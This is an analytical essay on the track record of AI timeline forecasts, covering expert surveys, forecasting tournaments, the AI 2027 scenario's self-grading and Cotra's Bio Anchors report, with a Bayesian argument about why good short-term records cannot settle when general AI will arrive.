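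Famous statements are a poor sample of what the field believed. Most of the computer scientists Michie polled in the early 1970s expected human-level AI to take more than 40 years, and they were right. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) suggests that recorded predictions lean early because optimists are more likely to become experts and early dates are more likely to be published. AI Impacts guesses that the first effect shifts predictions earlier by around two decades and the second by less than one.

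Armstrong and Sotala tried to study past predictions systematically. They had a database of 257 predictions going back to the 1950s, and they reduced each of the 95 that gave a timeline for human-level AI to a single year. Dates 15 to 25 years ahead were the most common. A popular joke at the time was that people predict AI will arrive just before they die, but they found no sign of this. They also reported that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's.

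That last finding was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that the public dataset had no column for whether a person was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had misread a column about how each person reached the prediction, so some people, including Ray Kurzweil and I. J. Good, were counted as both experts and non-experts. Sotala (2016), in a post also called *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, agreed and noted that Grace could find the error only because the data were public. When Armstrong recounted, 54% of predictions by researchers working on general AI fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for people who were neither researchers nor futurists. The data are very sparse, but the groups seem to differ, with researchers working on general AI among the most optimistic.

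Forecasts still clustered around 20 years ahead after the correction. This needn't be irrational, though it looks bad. Someone who sees a constant 3.4% chance of success each year will always expect about a 50% chance of success within 20 years, because $0.966^{20} \approx 0.5$. But decades without success should have lowered the 3.4% estimate.

### Dates for particular tasks

The AI Impacts surveys also asked researchers to date specific tasks, which gives a much better test. Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, an essay from 2023, compared the median dates from two surveys with what had happened by then. A selection:

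| Task | Date given in 2016 | Date given in 2022 | Achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker at World Series level | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Write simple Python programs | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Answer questions with no definite answer | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |
| Write a high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Beat the best players of Angry Birds | 2020 | 2024 | Not by 2023 |
| Prove theorems fit for a top journal | 2066 | 2037 | Not by 2023 |

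The researchers surveyed in 2016 did well. By Alexander's count, their forecasts were too early for six tasks and too late for six. A second survey, in 2022, produced very bad forecasts. By 2023, AI had done nine of the tasks on its list, all sooner than the researchers expected, and they had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of being done so soon. AI had done some of them, including the poker task, before the survey went out. ChatGPT did five more about three months after the survey, though the researchers had expected them to take between four and ten years.

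Alexander suspects that people pick a number of years that sounds reasonable for a hard problem and add it to the current year. Over the six years between the surveys, the typical predicted date moved later by three years. If he is right, the 2016 group was lucky rather than skilled, because its stock answer of a few years happened to be about right.

Alexander's grading is rough. He counted human-level speech transcription and building a 3D scene from video as achieved when scoring the 2016 survey but not the 2022 one. Without those two, the 2016 group would have been too late on four tasks and too early on six. The 2022 result is so lopsided that no such change would reverse it.

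The largest errors were in forecasts about mathematics. In the 2023 survey, according to VentureBeat's *Survey says there’s a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*, researchers gave AI even odds of solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, by 2050. Todd reports that the median a year later was about 2054. AI seems to have solved one of the Millennium Prize Problems, Navier–Stokes, in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. Todd had put the chance of such a solution by the end of 2027 at 7%, and mentions Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few who foresaw the progress in mathematics, in a forecast that Gary Marcus had called "pure fantasy".

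A formal score may not reflect this miss. The September 2026 proof comes too late to meet the Clay Institute's publication rule by 2027, so Dan Mayland's 2% forecast for that date should score almost perfectly even if the proof is correct.

### Underestimates since 2022

The best comparison of different kinds of forecasters comes from a 2022 tournament with 169 domain experts and superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group assigned to the actual outcomes of four AI questions, three of which concern tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension.

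| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The same forecasters overestimated progress in some other technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be far cheaper by 2024 than it was, and the superforecasters' median forecast for carbon dioxide captured from the air was 32 times the real amount. Across the 38 questions that had resolved, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individuals in neither group beat a simple extrapolation of the current trend.

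The LEAP panel's early forecasts were also too low. In late 2025 its median expert expected the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro to be 14% in 2026, but GPT-5.2 scored 33% within weeks. Todd, who sits on the panel, had forecast 23% for the end of 2026, and says the best score had reached 53% by the end of 2025. On a set of 15 problems, 53% would be eight solved, so a few lucky solutions can change the score a lot. The panel's experts were low again in spring 2026, when they expected an 80% time horizon of 3.4 hours by the end of the year. METR measured 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

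Todd's review of the 18 months to October 2026 ranked the groups of forecasters in the same order as the tournament. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders slightly overestimated it, and what they promised in six months tended to take six to eighteen. Todd's own forecast for FrontierMath, more bullish than most, was 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but models had reached 94% by September 2026. Todd blames two mistakes. One was to assume a rate between the fast trend since 2024 and the slower one before it, when the fast trend continued. The other was to think in percentage points, although on a steady exponential a rise from 10% to 20% takes as long as one from 2% to 4%.

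### A year in which the forecasts were about right

Underestimation wasn't universal. The 421 people in AI Digest's survey, most of whom expected general AI soon, forecast the end of 2025 and did fairly well on tests, according to Epoch AI:

| Measure | When first asked | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 is an expert's level) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
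| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The median forecast for FrontierMath was very close to the actual result, partly by coincidence. People who answered before OpenAI announced o3 were about 30% too low and those who answered afterwards were about 10% too high, so the median of the whole group fell between them.

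Respondents could also give a range that they thought 80% likely to contain the answer. For the five tests, between 70% and 87% of the ranges contained it, which is respectable, but for revenue only 58% did. The respondents were probably among the people most bullish about AI, yet they underestimated revenue by nearly half.

### The AI 2027 scenario

The AI Futures Project graded its own scenario, *AI 2027*, by comparing the pace of real events with the scenario's pace for each measurable prediction. Its *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put overall progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace in February. By August, *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) had raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%.

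The project turns a pace into a date by stretching the calendar. If the scenario puts an event $L$ months after its publication in April 2025, and reality moves at a fraction $m$ of the scenario's speed, the event should arrive after

$$\frac{L}{m}$$

months. The scenario has full automation of coding at around the start of 2027, so $L$ is about 21. A pace of 65% gives the end of 2027, and 90% gives March 2027. Allowing for slower growth in compute and staff moved February's estimate to mid-2028.

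These percentages are rough because they depend on how the predictions are counted. In February, averaging over categories of prediction gave 58–66%, but counting each prediction separately gave 75–84%, mainly because seven of the fifteen concerned compute, which was mostly on schedule. Time horizons were growing at 1.04 times the scenario's pace when measured against a corrected curve, but at 0.66 times against the faulty curve the project had originally published. By August, the scenario's clearest failures were political. The survey measure of public concern had not risen, and China had not merged its AI projects into one national effort.

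Still, few scenarios are specific enough to be proved wrong like this. This one was too cautious about revenue. It forecast that the largest AI company would make $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic's annualized revenue was around $65 billion.

### Radiologists, and AI smarter than anyone

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years, and that people should stop training them. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) notes that the number of American radiologists rose by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023, to 36,024, and that there is still a shortage. These figures show that Hinton's advice was bad, but not whether software reads scans better than radiologists, which is what he forecast. Hospitals might keep hiring radiologists either way.

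Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 failed. GPT-5, released that August, couldn't durably learn anything from experience. The ledger also lists as missed Dario Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code by 2025 and Sam Altman's that agents would join the workforce that year. Of the ledger's five settled forecasts, only the one about an Olympiad gold medal came true.

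The ledger's success rate of one in five seems to contradict Todd's conclusion because the two cover different kinds of forecasts and treat lateness differently. The ledger collects the "loudest" public predictions, and forecasts of modest progress rarely get that much attention. Todd mostly reviewed numerical forecasts, many of them from a panel. A prediction that takes three times as long as promised to come true is a miss in the ledger, but Todd says to expect roughly that delay when a company leader makes a forecast.

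Even careful grading involves judgment. The AI Futures Project rated its own claim that AI agents would function "more like employees" in 2025 as fairly accurate, while a very similar claim by Altman is marked as failed in the ledger. State of AI Report (2026), an annual review that grades its own predictions, counts 31 hits in 59 and argues that a coin toss is the wrong comparison because most of its predictions are of unusual events. That is reasonable, but it also means the hit rate depends on how bold the editors chose to be. The fairest records come from people who all answered the same questions, set in advance by someone else.

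### Tests and effects in the world

Forecasters have tended to underestimate how quickly AI's test scores would improve and overestimate how soon wider effects would follow. Three of the ledger's four misses concern work. Open Philanthropy found something similar in a Metaculus tournament with cash prizes, where forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in compute, research publications and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators. But Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or GDP by now.

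Revenue is an exception, because it is a real-world effect that even enthusiasts underestimated. The three companies' combined revenue rate rose about 4.8-fold during 2025. But customers can spend a great deal on a tool that makes their staff faster without replacing anyone, so revenue is stronger evidence of usefulness than of progress toward general AI.

Most scored forecasts are about tests, which resolve quickly and clearly. RE-Bench, for example, has seven well-defined problems with quick feedback, and Epoch AI warns that a high score wouldn't show that AI can automate research. A forecaster with an excellent record of predicting test results may therefore not be as good at predicting when AI will be able to automate research.

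### Why a good record cannot settle the date

In Epoch AI's data, people who expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) after 2030 did slightly better on the benchmark questions than people who expected it by 2030. The groups averaged +0.059 and −0.014 respectively, while individual scores ran from about −6 to 2. A gap that size would often turn up by chance ($p = 0.39$).

Suppose a reader wants to know whether the early camp, $E$, or the late camp, $L$, is right, and learns some near-term result $D$. Then

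$$\frac{P(E \mid D)}{P(L \mid D)} = \frac{P(E)}{P(L)} \times \frac{P(D \mid E)}{P(D \mid L)}.$$

Only the last ratio gives the reader a reason to favor one camp over the other, however impressive the result is and however well both camps predicted it. If the result was 1.1 times as probable on the early camp's view as on the other camp's, a reader who gave the early camp a 50% chance of being right moves to about 52%.

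Epoch's comparison also covers a narrower range of views than it appears to. Ninety per cent of the respondents expected HLMI by 2040, so most of the "late" group expected it in the 2030s, and very few of them held the views of a typical LEAP expert. Training models to reason raised most of the scores on the five tests together, so the results were not independent.

Nearly all forecasters expected slower progress on benchmarks than occurred. Those whose late dates for general AI rested on that expectation should move them earlier. It's much less clear that forecasters should do so if they expect test scores to rise faster than AI's ability to do jobs. LEAP's experts, answering in spring 2026, expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks reliably by 2030 and, if it happens this century, general AI by 2050. If the first arrives in 2028, after two years instead of four, an expert who still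 thinks the rest will take 20 years should change the date for general AI to 2048. An expert who concludes that everything is happening twice as fast should change it to 2038. The record on benchmarks doesn't show which correction is right.

In the 2022 tournament, forecasters' short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-run catastrophic risks. These estimates concern danger rather than dates, but here too, comparing track records did little to resolve the long-range disagreement. Forecasting skill may not even transfer between kinds of short-range question. AI systems now equal or beat top human forecasters on ordinary questions, but Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that about a year earlier they did significantly worse on conditional questions, which ask what would happen if something else did.

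### Evidence that could

Questions on which the camps disagree would be far more informative. One might be whether, by the end of 2028, a company will sell AI that does an accountant's whole job for a year without supervision. If the early camp says 50% and the late camp 5%, a reader who started out giving the camps equal odds would put 91% on the early camp after a "yes" and 34% after a "no". Few existing surveys were designed to find such questions, though some will resolve in 2030 anyway. The tournament asked about labour-force participation in rich countries and software's share of the American economy. It also asked whether Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that general AI exists. Superforecasters gave this 1% and experts 9%, which is a wide disagreement, though the result depends on one philosopher's opinion.

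Long-range models can also fail early because their inputs are wrong, and these failures are more useful. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* found that Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report had been close on spending and the price of computation but had badly underestimated algorithmic progress, which was about 200% a year, not the 30% it had assumed. Cotra had relied mainly on one paper about image recognition, where the easy gains had already been made. With compute growing 3.6-fold a year, correcting the rate of algorithmic progress cuts the time needed for a tenfold gain in effective compute from about 18 months to under 12.

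The same article calls Cotra's date about twenty years too late. That judgment is premature because it compares the forecast with newer forecasts rather than with the event. But the input was wrong, and this became clear within about five years of the report, decades before the forecast date. The model's other main input, how much computation general AI needs, can't be tested this way until somebody builds general AI.
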